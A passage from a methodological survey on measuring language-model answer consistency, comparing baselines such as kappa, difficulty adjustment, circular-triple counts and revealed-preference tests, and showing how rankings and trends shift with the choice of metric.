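An analyst could fairly call the mixed-difficulty model slightly consistent. It answers 53% of questions correctly in both phrasings, so when it gets one phrasing right, its chance of getting the other right is 0.53/0.70, or 76%, compared with 70% overall. Knowing whether it got one phrasing right therefore helps predict whether it will get the other right.

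Another analyst would attribute this to shared difficulty, because agreement would still be 0.66 if each second phrasing were replaced with an unrelated question of the same difficulty. The analysts agree on the data but disagree on whether differences in difficulty between questions should count towards the model's consistency.

With only one answer to each phrasing, we can't tell where the agreement comes from. The mixed-difficulty model is right on both phrasings of 53% of questions, right only on the first for 17%, right only on the second for 17%, and wrong on both for 13%. A second model would produce the same four percentages if it gave a fixed answer to 19% of questions, correct for 70% of them, and had an independent 70% chance of being right on each phrasing of the rest. Repeated runs would distinguish the two, because the mixed-difficulty model's success rate on each question would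 be 90% or 50%, while the second model's would be 100%, 0% or 70%.

The baseline also depends on whose success rates define difficulty. Separate queries to a model without memory are independent once the success rate for each phrasing is known. If those rates are *p* + *d* for one phrasing and *p* − *d* for the other, expected agreement is 2*d*² lower than for two answers that both have success rate *p*. So when difficulty is the model's own average success rate on a question, expected agreement can match the baseline but never exceed it, and the shortfall measures how much the wording affects the success rate.

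Agreement can exceed the difficulty baseline only if the baseline uses success rates from a source other than the model under test, such as other models or people. Suppose other models succeed on 90% of attempts at the easy questions and 50% at the hard ones, while the model under test always solves or always fails each question. Its agreement is 1, far above the baseline of 0.66 calculated from the other models' success rates.

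### Difficulty as a confound in repeated runs

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, faced this problem when testing whether varied behaviour predicts errors. Four models each attempted 200 HotpotQA questions ten times, using tools to search and read documents. A question counted as consistent if the ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, and as inconsistent if they followed four or more. Accuracy was 82% to 87% on consistent questions and 41% to 65% on inconsistent ones.

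Hard questions could cause both varied behaviour and errors. Mehta therefore sorted the questions by average success across all four models into 132 easy, 32 medium and 36 hard ones. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate each model was on consistent questions. The last column averages the three groups, weighted by number of questions.

| Model | All questions | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average within groups |
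|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 45.3 | 16.5 | 34.3 | −4.2 | 15.6 |
| GPT-5 | 32.8 | 6.8 | 15.0 | 8.9 | 8.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.1 | −0.5 | 6.4 | −5.8 | −0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.6 | 11.2 | 6.7 | −5.6 | 7.5 |

Allowing for difficulty removes more than half the gap for every model and all of it for Claude. Mehta attributes Claude's result to its high accuracy, which left little room for a gap. Some groups are tiny. For example, Llama had only six consistent questions of medium difficulty.

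The negative gaps on hard questions depend on the scoring rule. The main rule accepted an answer only if it contained the official one or was contained in it, so "Kelly Osbourne" failed against the official answer "Kelly Lee Osbourne". With a rule based on shared words, all four gaps on hard questions were positive, ranging from 9 to 16 points.

The measure of difficulty is also imperfect, because it includes the runs of the model being tested. A question counts as easy only if the four models' average success rate is at least 80%. If one model always fails, the average can't exceed 75%, so the easy group excludes every question that any model always gets wrong. This could bias the gap in either direction, since some of those failures involve consistent behaviour and others don't. Averaging over only the other three models would avoid the problem.

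For some purposes, such as warning users of likely errors, the score should still reflect question difficulty. The warning is useful even if the runs disagree only because the question is hard. Mehta also had the agents answer only when three runs agreed. For three of the models, this raised accuracy from between 74% and 82% on single runs to 87% or 88%, and they still answered 54% to 62% of questions.

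### Guessing rates set by the test

The accuracy and difficulty baselines require an answer key. Without one, researchers can calculate chance agreement from the test's format. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models to produce something with a given property, such as a valid example of a concept, and then to judge whether it had that property. They set chance agreement at 1/2 for yes/no judgements and 1/K for a choice among K options, then rescaled the scores as kappa does.

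This baseline describes a model that guesses evenly, but real models often favor one answer. Mistral Large scored 0.64 when judging its own valid examples and −0.44 when judging its own invalid ones. With chance set at 1/2, those scores correspond to agreeing with itself 82% and 28% of the time. A tendency to call most things valid would explain both numbers. A model that said "valid" 77% of the time, regardless of the example, would agree with itself on 77% of its valid examples and 23% of its invalid ones. Measured against that baseline, Mistral Large's scores would be about 0.22 and 0.06.

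### Ratings of arguments with no agreed answer

Experts in philosophy may disagree about the answer but still agree that two wordings of an argument deserve the same rating. Caspar Oesterheld tested whether this kind of consistency could be used to measure philosophical competence, and perhaps as a training target. He reported preliminary results in a blog post republished on the forum LessWrong.

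Oesterheld used LMCA, a dataset that contains 560 texts defending a position and 1,461 critiques of them, with expert ratings, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. He had models reword the critiques slightly and approved 398 rewrites by hand. Each model then rated both versions 20 to 40 times on a scale from 0 to 1.

He wanted the squared difference between the average scores that a model would give the two versions over unlimited runs. The averages of a few dozen runs differ by luck even if wording has no effect, so simply squaring their difference gives too high a result. Oesterheld corrects for this as follows:

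estimate = (difference in sample means)² − (variance of *X* + variance of *Y*)/*n*

Here *X* and *Y* are the individual scores for the two versions, and *n* is the number of runs for each. Suppose the sample means are 0.60 and 0.50, each score has a standard deviation of 0.2, and there are 20 runs per version. The squared difference between the means is 0.01, and we expect 0.004 of that from luck, so the estimate is 0.006. An individual estimate can be negative, but the method is correct on average.

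A judge could get a low average squared difference by giving every critique nearly the same score. Some of Oesterheld's randomly generated prompts made this more likely, because all their worked examples had low ratings. He therefore divided the average squared difference by the variance of the judge's scores over the whole dataset. Shrinking all the scores to a tenth of their former range divides both quantities by 100, so the ratio stays the same.

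The habit baseline for ratings is the inconsistency expected between two scores drawn independently from a judge's usual scores. Their expected squared difference is twice the variance of those scores, so dividing by the variance gives a chance level of 2. One minus half this normalised inconsistency corresponds to kappa.

Oesterheld compared this inconsistency with judge loss, which measures how often a judge ranks critiques differently from the experts. Lower is better on both, so a positive correlation means that greater consistency tends to go with greater accuracy.

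| Comparison | Number of judges | Pearson correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 32 | 0.38 | 0.030 |
| GPT-5 Nano with different prompts | 116 | 0.24 | 0.0095 |
| Haiku 3 with different prompts | 105 | 0.027 | 0.78 |

The correlation across models leaves out one model that was about ten times as inconsistent as the next worst. Including it lowers the correlation to 0.19, although the rank correlation hardly changes. General ability could also explain the correlation, because it closely tracks performance on the dataset.

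Oesterheld considers the comparison of prompts more important because it is a crude version of training a model to be consistent. A correlation of 0.24 means inconsistency accounts for only about 6% of the variation in judge loss. The true relationship may be stronger, because the confidence intervals for individual prompts were wide and measurement error of that size weakens a correlation. There was no clear evidence of a relationship for Haiku 3.

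He warns that a judge can exploit the normalisation by giving extreme scores. Scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 have a variance of 0.083, while an equal mix of zeros and ones has a variance of 0.25. An average squared difference of 0.01 would give a normalised inconsistency of 0.12 in the first case and 0.04 in the second. Scores of 0 and 1 may also be easier to repeat.

The normalisation also does not detect a judge that relies on a superficial feature left unchanged by rewording. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a follow-up on the same dataset, illustrates the risk. Before training, Qwen 3.6-27B gave an average score of 0.72 to 58 model-written critiques that experts had rated at 0.1 or below. Rewording the critiques hardly changed its ratings. Training made it more accurate, but its ratings were about as stable as before, so consistency across wordings would not have revealed the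 improvement.

### Circular preferences

Statisticians faced the same problem with people's preferences long before language models existed. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no ranking fits all three choices. In 1940, Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed counting these circular triples. Three comparisons have eight possible outcomes, two of which are circular, so a judge who flips a coin for each comparison produces a circular triple a quarter of the time.

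Their coefficient of consistency is 1 minus the number of circular triples divided by the largest number possible. With *n* items, this maximum is *n*(*n*² − 1)/24 if *n* is odd and *n*(*n*² − 4)/24 if *n* is even. Software documentation from the University of Tübingen reproduces their example of a dog choosing between six foods. Five of the 20 triples were circular, out of a maximum of eight, so the coefficient was 0.375. But random choices would also produce five circular triples on average, so the dog showed no consistency beyond chance.

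The coefficient is 0 only when there are as many circular triples as possible, which is worse than random. From the formulas, its expected value for random choices is 3/(*n* + 1) for odd *n* and 3/(*n* + 2) for even *n*, so it falls from 0.375 with six items to 0.09 with 30. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) gives the same figure for 30 items, rounded to 0.1. Rescaling the coefficient like kappa removes this dependence on the number of items and gives a score of 1 minus four times the share of triples that are circular.

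In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) applied the coefficient to language models that prioritised homeless households for housing and emergency patients for treatment. They also compared rankings between runs, because a model could produce a perfectly consistent ranking in each run but a different one each time. Llama models had the fewest circular preferences, while Qwen produced the most stable rankings between runs.

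A model that always picks the case shown first can get a perfect consistency coefficient if researchers present every pair in the order of a fixed list, because its choices will reproduce that list. Randomising the order within each pair would make the same model's choices look random.

The share of circular triples also depends on how difficult the comparisons are. If a judge picks the better item with probability 0.9 in each comparison, 9% of triples are circular. If the items are so similar that the probability is 0.6, the share is 24%, almost the 25% expected from coin flips. *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026) develops confidence intervals for the coefficient that allow these probabilities to differ between pairs.

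Counting triples also gives some inconsistent choices more weight than others. In an otherwise perfect ranking of six items, preferring the last to the first creates four circular triples, while preferring the third to the first creates only one. Slater (1961), in *Inconsistencies in a schedule of paired comparisons*, objected that Kendall and Babington Smith had justified counting triples only by simplicity and convenience. He instead counted the inconsistent choices themselves, which gives one in both cases. In simulations in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026), a test based on circular triples often missed inconsistency that a method using all the comparisons together detected.

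### Random choices that look rational

Economists test whether a person's purchases could come from stable preferences. If a shopper buys basket A when basket B would have cost no more, and later buys B when A would have been cheaper, no stable preferences can explain both purchases. Passing this test means little if the prices made contradictions unlikely. *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization* (Bronars, 1987) therefore measured how often random choices fail the test.

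*The Power of Revealed Preference Tests* (Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh, 2013) applied this idea to two experiments. In one, people divided money between themselves and a partner, and 9% of them contradicted themselves. In the other, they traded the size of a prize against the chance of winning it, and 44% contradicted themselves. Random choosers, who were equally likely to pick any option they could afford, contradicted themselves 75% of the time in the first experiment and 91% in the second. People were more consistent than random choosers in both.

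These figures depend on how random choice is defined. Another of Bronars's methods centres the random choices on the average choice people actually made. The failure rate then falls from 75% to 44% in the first experiment, but only from 91% to 86% in the second.

Andreoni and colleagues object that evenly spread random choices don't reflect how people behave. An experiment might easily detect inconsistency in random choosers but have little chance of detecting it in real people, whose choices are distributed differently. One alternative is to build artificial people by drawing each choice at random from those that participants made in the same situation. In an example with two people and two budgets, evenly spread choices fail the consistency test about 12% of the time. Choices drawn from what the two people actually chose fail either 25% of the time or never, depending on what those choices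 were.

This method combines the choices of people with different tastes, which can create contradictions that none of them would make. Andreoni and colleagues reduce the problem by drawing mostly from people who chose similarly in other situations. The equivalent for a single language model is to draw from its own answers, as the habit baseline does.

Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational?*, reverse the usual burden of proof by assuming that a consumer behaves randomly unless the data provide enough evidence against it. They simulate random behaviour by permutation, or reshuffling. The same approach could work for a consistency test. Reshuffling a model's second answers across all questions gives the accuracy baseline if the answers are marked right or wrong, and the habit baseline if the answers themselves are compared. Reshuffling only among equally difficult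 questions gives the difficulty baseline.

### Data that would settle the choice

Researchers can separate these explanations by asking each question in several phrasings and running each phrasing several times. Suppose two runs of the same phrasing are both right or both wrong 66% of the time, compared with 62% for two phrasings of the same question and 58% for different questions. Agreement is then eight points higher when the same phrasing is repeated than when the questions differ, and four of those points remain when the question is reworded. Comparing only separate runs also avoids the bias of estimating each success rate from a few attempts.

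Each question needs several phrasings, because one careless paraphrase could cause all the disagreement on it. The researcher also needs success rates from other models of similar ability to judge whether the remaining agreement reflects how hard the questions are in general. Without an answer key, the researcher can apply the same design to the answers themselves, as long as they check for habits such as always choosing the first option.

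Whether difficulty should count as consistency depends on the purpose of the measurement, so more data can't settle it. A company that wants to know which answers to check by hand should count it, while a researcher testing whether a training method helps a model connect two phrasings should exclude it. Researchers should therefore state their purpose before choosing a baseline, since the mixed-difficulty model's kappa can be 0, 0.19 or 0.32 on the same answers, depending on which one they choose.

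## Whether trends and rankings survive a change of metric

Researchers often rank models by consistency or plot it against model size. The ranking or trend can depend on the measure they choose, even if the models differ only in accuracy. In a hypothetical example, five models answer a four-option test in two wordings. All questions are equally hard, a model's two answers to a question are independent, and its errors are spread evenly over the wrong options.

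| Measure | Accuracy 0.30 | Accuracy 0.50 | Accuracy 0.70 | Accuracy 0.90 | Accuracy 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Kappa on correctness | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agreement when both answers are wrong | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| Pass/fail error-incoherence | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

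Better models are more consistent when measured by raw agreement, but outcome consistency is lowest for models of middling accuracy. Error-incoherence suggests that failures become more erratic as models improve, while the other two measures show no change. Rabanser et al. and Hägele et al. both based their reported trends on measures that vary with accuracy.

Measures that require many answers to match rise later and more steeply as accuracy improves. If the same models answered six wordings of each question, all six answers would match on 2% of questions at 50% accuracy, 12% at 70%, 53% at 90% and 83% at 97%.

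Real models don't follow these assumptions exactly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reported that accurate models tend to share wrong answers, as do models that have the same developer or architecture or are similar in size. Together with accuracy, these characteristics explained 34% to 62% of the variation in agreement. A rise in this measure is still better evidence of a real change than a rise in raw agreement, because accuracy alone would leave it flat.

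### Opposite correlations in small and large models

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* reports a correlation between accuracy and consistency of −0.51 for smaller models and 0.79 for larger ones, a real example of a trend that is hard to interpret. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues took about 53,000 four-option questions from six tests of science, general knowledge, common sense and reading, and had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each. They tested 34 models on the original questions and all the paraphrases. They always took the option with the highest probability as the model's answer, so random sampling did not affect the results.

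The researchers counted a question as consistent if a model chose the same option all six times. On average, models did so on roughly 70% to 85% of questions. The researchers plotted accuracy against consistency, with one point for each model on each test. They classed models with up to 15 billion parameters as small.

Models recorded as choosing the same option on nearly every question could explain most of the negative correlation. The six weakest models come from five developers, but their accuracies are almost identical on each test: 22% on one, 25% on another, and 27% on a third. On MMLU, all six scored 23%. Guessing evenly among the options on about 19,000 questions would give 25%, plus or minus 0.6 points. Most likely, all six models nearly always chose the same option, or the software that read their answers nearly always recorded the same one. Each model's consistency would then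 be close to 100%, and its accuracy would be the share of questions for which that option was correct.

A rough calculation shows that six such models can turn a positive correlation between accuracy and consistency negative. It uses the average accuracies of the 25 smaller models and assumes that consistency among the other 19 rises linearly with accuracy, from 60% at 30% accuracy to 80% at 80% accuracy. The correlation among those 19 is therefore exactly 1. Adding six models with 24% accuracy and 100% consistency changes it to −0.45, close to the published figure.

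Lunardi and colleagues suggest that weak models repeat an answer because they barely understand the question. They add that this doesn't explain why the most "stubborn" models are also wrong most often. But it does explain it if those models choose answers by their position in the list, because always choosing the same position on a four-option test is right only about a quarter of the time.

The positive correlation among larger models rests on about 50 points from very few models. Only eight models are known to exceed 15 billion parameters, or nine if GPT-4o mini belongs in this group. In the published accuracies of these nine models, about two thirds of the variation is between tests and only one third is between models on the same test. The models averaged 92% on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 70% on RACE, a reading test. If a model's answers to six wordings of a question were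 unrelated, they would all match on about 62% of questions at the SciQ accuracy and 12% at the RACE accuracy. The correlation could therefore mostly reflect models giving less stable answers on harder tests.

Neither explanation accounts for the overall level of consistency. An average of 70% to 85% is far above what unrelated answers would produce for most of these models, so the answers to different wordings must share a cause, whether that is understanding, tempting wrong options or the difficulty of the question.

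The two explanations also don't account for why models lose accuracy on paraphrases. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models did worse on the paraphrases than on the original wording, and only one did better. Lunardi and colleagues suspect that models had seen older tests during training, but with only six tests, the correlation between a test's age and the number of models that did worse on its paraphrases was not significant.

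Rankings by accuracy hardly changed when the questions were paraphrased. Kendall's tau between the original and paraphrased rankings was above 0.9 on every test, so more than 95% of pairs kept their order. Stable rankings were easier to get because average accuracy ranged from 24% to 87% and most models were far apart. The comparison also used the same measure for every wording, so it doesn't show that a ranking would survive a change of measure. Among the 45 vision models that Athreya and Malladi tested, the rank correlation between accuracy and kappa with people was only 0.38.

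### One model family under several measures

Faghih and colleagues conclude that larger models answer more consistently, based partly on six sizes of Qwen 3. They don't adjust for accuracy, but readers can do so from the published figures, which give each model's accuracy on the original wording, the share of its right answers that became wrong in the majority vote across wordings, and the share of its wrong answers that became right.

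On TruthfulQA, the smallest model answered 20.4% of the original questions correctly. In the majority vote, it got 27.1% of those wrong and 5.1% of the others right. It was therefore right both times on 14.9% of all questions, right only on the original on 5.5%, right only in the majority vote on 4.1%, and wrong both times on 75.5%. Agreement in correctness is 0.90, chance agreement is 0.68, and kappa is 0.70. The table below shows the same calculation for the other sizes.

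| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy | Same label | Agreement in correctness | Right answers kept | Wrong answers still wrong | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 20% | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 1.7 billion | 17% | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| 4 billion | 36% | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| 8 billion | 47% | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 14 billion | 63% | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
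| 32 billion | 65% | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.76 |

The third column uses three labels: correct, incorrect and declined to answer. By that measure, larger models are more consistent, but agreement in correctness stays about the same across model sizes. The difference comes from questions on which a model switched between a wrong answer and no answer. These made up about 12% of questions for the smallest model and 3% for the largest. Larger models also keep more of their right answers, but in most cases they keep fewer of their wrong ones.

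Kappa mostly rises with model size, but some of the differences are small. The 0.6-billion-parameter model has higher raw agreement than the 8-billion model (0.904 against 0.877) and lower kappa, but sampling error could produce either difference with fewer than 400 questions per model. The gap in kappa between the 1.7-billion and 8-billion models is large enough to be convincing, although their raw agreement is almost the same.

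On GSM8K's school mathematics questions, agreement in correctness rises from 0.82 for the smallest model to 0.96 for the largest, but kappa rises only from 0.63 to 0.67. Higher accuracy alone would produce nearly all of the improvement in agreement. Letting the smallest model reason at length before answering raises its accuracy from 63% to 84% and its agreement from 0.82 to 0.88, while kappa falls from 0.63 to 0.54. The gain in agreement is statistically clear, but the fall in kappa is not quite statistically clear.

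Comparing models of equal accuracy makes an adjustment unnecessary. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) made this comparison between GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, GPT-4.1-mini. Fifty-three people on a graduate computer science course wrote their own prompts and sampled 50 answers to each question. Consistency was the share of the 50 answers that matched the most common one.

On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, average consistency was 0.89 for GPT-4.1 and 0.82 for the mini version. GPT-4.1's most common answer was correct on 48% of questions, and the mini version's on 52%. Nobody had recorded the exact model versions, so Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with fixed versions and a single prompt. Both models were right on 48% of these, and their consistency was again 0.89 and 0.82, so higher accuracy can't explain the gap in consistency. Ding suggests that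 training after the initial phase may concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right, but doesn't test this.

However, the gap doesn't appear on AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Both models had a consistency of 0.46 there, although the larger one was less accurate. A claim that consistency rises with size in this family would therefore hold on only one of the two tests.

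### The earlier dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had already debated whether the choice of metric can create a trend with model size. In 2022 several groups reported emergent abilities, which seem absent in small models and appear suddenly in larger ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps came from how the models were scored.

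Their argument starts from the probability *p* that a model gets one token right. A token is a small unit of text, such as a digit. If an answer has *L* tokens and the errors are independent, then

exact-match accuracy ≈ *p*^*L*

expected number of wrong tokens ≈ *L*(1 − *p*)

Suppose the answer has five digits and *p* rises in equal steps from 0.4 to 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. The expected number of wrong digits falls steadily from 3 to 2, 1 and 0. Exact-match accuracy goes from 1% to 8%, 33% and 100%, which looks like a sudden leap. A small test can exaggerate this. With 50 questions, a model with 1% accuracy has a 60% chance of getting them all wrong, which would make it seem to lack the ability altogether.

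Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether trends survive a change of metric on GPT-3 models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. On answers with four or five digits, exact-match accuracy jumped as the models got larger. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of changes needed to correct an answer, performance improved smoothly. They also wrote more test questions and found that even the smallest models did better than chance.

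They then examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, where more than 92% of the emergent abilities that another researcher had identified appeared under two metrics: exact match and a multiple-choice score that gives credit only if the correct option has the highest probability. This count would mean less if most tasks used those metrics. As a more direct test, they rescored the LaMDA models with the Brier score on tasks where the models had shown jumps in performance, and the jumps disappeared.

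Consistency scores such as bundle consistency, pass^k and the requirement of six identical answers have the same structure as exact match, because they count a success only when several answers are all right or all the same. A steady rise in accuracy can therefore look like a sudden gain in reliability. Cavalin and colleagues plot accuracy at every consistency threshold, which at least shows whether a conclusion depends on the strictest one.

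Later work has narrowed the 2023 argument without overturning it. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured models' performance on two multiple-choice tests during training and plotted it against pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Accuracy, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score all improved only after the loss fell below a certain level. The last two metrics are continuous, so discontinuous scoring can't explain that threshold.

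*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) proposes another source of jumps. Among models of the same size trained from different random starting points, some may learn a task while others fail. As size increases, the share of models that succeed can grow gradually, but the most common result switches abruptly from failure to success. Someone who trains one model of each size will probably see only the abrupt switch.

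*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, concludes that the choice of metric explains only some reported cases. Researchers have seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) raises the question of whether an ability counts as emergent if it appears suddenly under a pass/fail score but gradually under a finer one. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), a follow-up to the 2023 paper, examines why scores on particular tasks are harder to predict than pre-training loss.

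The 2023 paper's method is useful for studying consistency, even though its explanation doesn't cover every case. Researchers can rescore the same answers using several measures. If a trend appears under one measure and disappears under another, it can't support a general claim that models become more consistent. If the trend appears under all of them, accuracy and scoring are less likely to be the cause, but question difficulty and faulty answer keys still could be.

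### Differences in accuracy, options and number of answers

When two models differ in accuracy, almost every raw score will differ too. The best check is to compare models with similar accuracy on the same questions, as in Ding's repeat experiment. If that isn't possible, researchers can report kappa beside its maximum possible value.

The number of answer options also changes the agreement expected by chance. At 60% accuracy, unrelated answers agree 52% of the time with two options, 41% with four and 38% with ten, so a model could seem to become less consistent just because the new test has more options. Researchers should adjust for chance agreement separately on each test before averaging the scores.

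The number of answers per question matters just as much. If a model guesses randomly among four options and consistency is measured as the share of its most common answer, the expected share is about 0.32 with 50 answers but 0.50 with five, because chance repetition makes up a larger share of a small sample. When all answers must match, each added answer is another chance for a mismatch. Lunardi and colleagues found that the share of consistent questions fell with each paraphrase they added.

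Averaging agreement over all pairs of separate answers avoids both biases. For other measures, a researcher can randomly discard answers until every model has the same number.

### Temperature and other settings

Two studies can get different consistency scores from the same model because one of them samples answers at random. If a model assigns a 60% probability to the correct option on a two-option question, it chooses that option every time at a temperature of zero, but at a temperature of 1, two of its answers agree only 52% of the time. Faghih and colleagues and Lunardi and colleagues both removed random sampling, while the participants in Ding's study used a temperature of 1. Ding's scores therefore can't be compared with those from the other two studies, even for the same models.

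Changing the prompt can also move accuracy and consistency in opposite directions. When Lunardi and colleagues had models reason step by step five times and took the majority answer, accuracy typically rose by less than 3%, while consistency fell by about 7%.

Repeated runs of the same wording give a baseline for measuring the effect of rewording. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) provides a similar baseline for questions about charts redrawn in different styles with the same data. Even when one feature, such as the plotting software, stayed the same, answers disagreed at a rate of roughly 0.35 to 0.40 because of random sampling and the remaining differences in style. Only disagreement above this level can count as an effect of changing that feature.

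### Unreadable answers

Models sometimes give answers that the scoring software can't read. Researchers may drop these answers, count them as wrong, or treat them as a separate category, and each choice affects the consistency score differently. Zhang and colleagues count an unreadable answer as different from every other answer, including other unreadable ones. To get their score, they divide the entropy of the answers (a measure of how spread out they are) by its largest possible value and subtract the result from 1. If three of four answers match and the fourth is unreadable, the score is 0.59, whereas dropping the fourth answer would raise it to 1.

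Counting unreadable answers as wrong can have the opposite effect. If a model fails to follow the answer format for both wordings of a question, a researcher who records only whether each answer is right or wrong will count this as agreement.

Dropping answers can also change which questions the comparison covers. In a small test by Ding, GPT-4.1-mini stated its confidence in a readable form for only 39 of 50 questions. Ding warns that this subset was favourable and made stated confidence look better than it was. Faghih and colleagues started with 511 TruthfulQA questions, but their results cover only 343 to 388 for the six Qwen models, and as few as 226 when the models reasoned at length. Some of the differences between those models may therefore arise because they were scored on different questions.

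Researchers can check whether answer format affects a ranking by reporting each model's share of missing answers and repeating the comparison on only the questions to which every model gave a readable answer. They can also calculate the score twice, once counting unreadable answers as disagreement and once excluding them. If the ranking changes, the answer format is affecting the result.

### Mistakes in the answer key

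Errors in the answer key can make measured kappa rise with capability. Suppose the key is wrong for 2% of the questions on a four-option test. A model whose true accuracy is 99% will usually give the right answer to both wordings of these questions and be marked wrong both times. Even if its true errors are independent, its measured kappa is 0.66. For a model with a true accuracy of 50%, the same faulty questions raise kappa to only 0.01.

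Across a series of such models, kappa would rise towards the top of its range, although none of the models connects the two wordings. The effect is largest for strong models because faulty questions account for most of their apparent errors.

Checking the whole answer key by hand takes much more work than checking only the questions that strong models repeatedly "miss". In the example, a test of 1,000 questions would have 20 with a faulty key, and the strong model would be marked wrong in both wordings on about 20 questions, almost all of them faulty. Researchers can correct or remove the faulty questions and recalculate. They should review the questions without knowing which model gave which answer, and should also check a random sample of the others, because removing only a favoured model's errors would bias the comparison.

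### Scores near the maximum

High average consistency leaves little room for models to differ, and it can hide whether consistency still predicts correctness. In Ding's study, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the GPQA results, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The rank correlation between consistency and correctness was 0.20 for GPT-4.1 and 0.35 for its mini version on the same questions.

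Because so many scores are near the maximum, consistency can't separate reliable answers from unreliable ones very well. Plotting the whole distribution shows this problem, which an average of 0.89 hides. Harder questions also help, as they do for kappa.

### Pooled results

Combining tests can produce a correlation that doesn't exist within any of them. The positive correlation in Lunardi and colleagues' study could have arisen this way, since most of the variation in accuracy was between tests. One check is to calculate the correlation separately for each test. Another is to subtract each test's average accuracy and consistency from the models' scores on that test before combining the points. Any uncertainty estimate should reflect the number of models, because six points from one model are not six independent observations.

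One part of a test can also dominate the overall result. In *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, scatter plots accounted for 150 of the 215 cases in which one model's most common answer was wrong, so that model's overall result largely reflected its performance on scatter plots.

Rankings can also change with the kind of rewording. Zhang and colleagues report how often GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were consistently wrong under ten kinds of test. Claude had the higher rate on seven of them, including paraphrases, translations and reordered options. GPT-5.5 had the higher rate on the other three, including negated questions, where its rate was 6.26% and Claude's was 0.24%. An average over all ten would depend on how many questions of each kind the researchers included.

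### Two models in opposite orders

Suppose models A and B both answer 1,000 questions in two wordings. A is 90% accurate in each wording and B is 60% accurate.

| Result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both wordings | 850 | 530 |
| Right only in the first | 50 | 70 |
| Right only in the second | 50 | 70 |
| Wrong in both wordings | 50 | 330 |
| Agreement in correctness (95% interval) | 0.90 (0.88 to 0.92) | 0.86 (0.84 to 0.88) |
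| Chance agreement | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Kappa (95% interval) | 0.44 (0.35 to 0.54) | 0.71 (0.66 to 0.75) |
| Right answers kept | 94% | 88% |
| Wrong answers still wrong | 50% | 83% |

A ranks first on raw agreement, but B ranks first on kappa. Neither result is likely to be due to sampling error. A switches between right and wrong on 100 questions and B on 140. If each model kept its accuracy but its answers to the same question were unrelated, A would switch on 180 questions and B on 480. A therefore switches 56% as often as expected by chance, and B only 29%.

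The conditional scores also give opposite rankings, because A repeats more of its right answers and B repeats more of its mistakes. Judging from these counts alone, B's higher kappa could still come from differences in difficulty between questions.

### A minimum report

Readers can check whether a ranking depends on the metric if researchers publish a table showing whether each answer was right or wrong, with a row for each question and a column for each wording and run. They could then calculate raw agreement in correctness, bundle consistency, kappa, relative consistency and the conditional scores based on correctness. To compare wrong answers with each other, they would also need the answers themselves.

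If only totals are available, the accuracy in each wording and the agreement in correctness are enough to reconstruct the four counts, by rearranging the formula for agreement. But totals don't show which questions two models both got wrong, so they can't support a comparison that accounts for difficulty.

A report should also give the accuracy for each wording and name the baseline used for any adjusted score, whether that is overall accuracy, the difficulty of each question, or the model's habits. It should state the number of options, the number of runs, the temperature, and how unreadable answers were treated, because each can change the score even if the model stays the same.

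Finally, each score and each difference between models needs a bootstrap confidence interval resampled by question, with both models' answers to a question kept together. Treating each answer as a separate observation can make the interval much too narrow. Ding's study has 5,300 rows of results but only 394 different questions. If all the rows for a question were identical, treating them as separate observations would make the interval almost four times too narrow. Ding therefore resampled by question as well as by participant, and the weaker link between consistency and correctness in GPT-4.1 remained with both methods.

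Researchers can publish results for each question without revealing the test. Ding released the answer counts for every participant and question under anonymous labels and left out the text of the GPQA questions.
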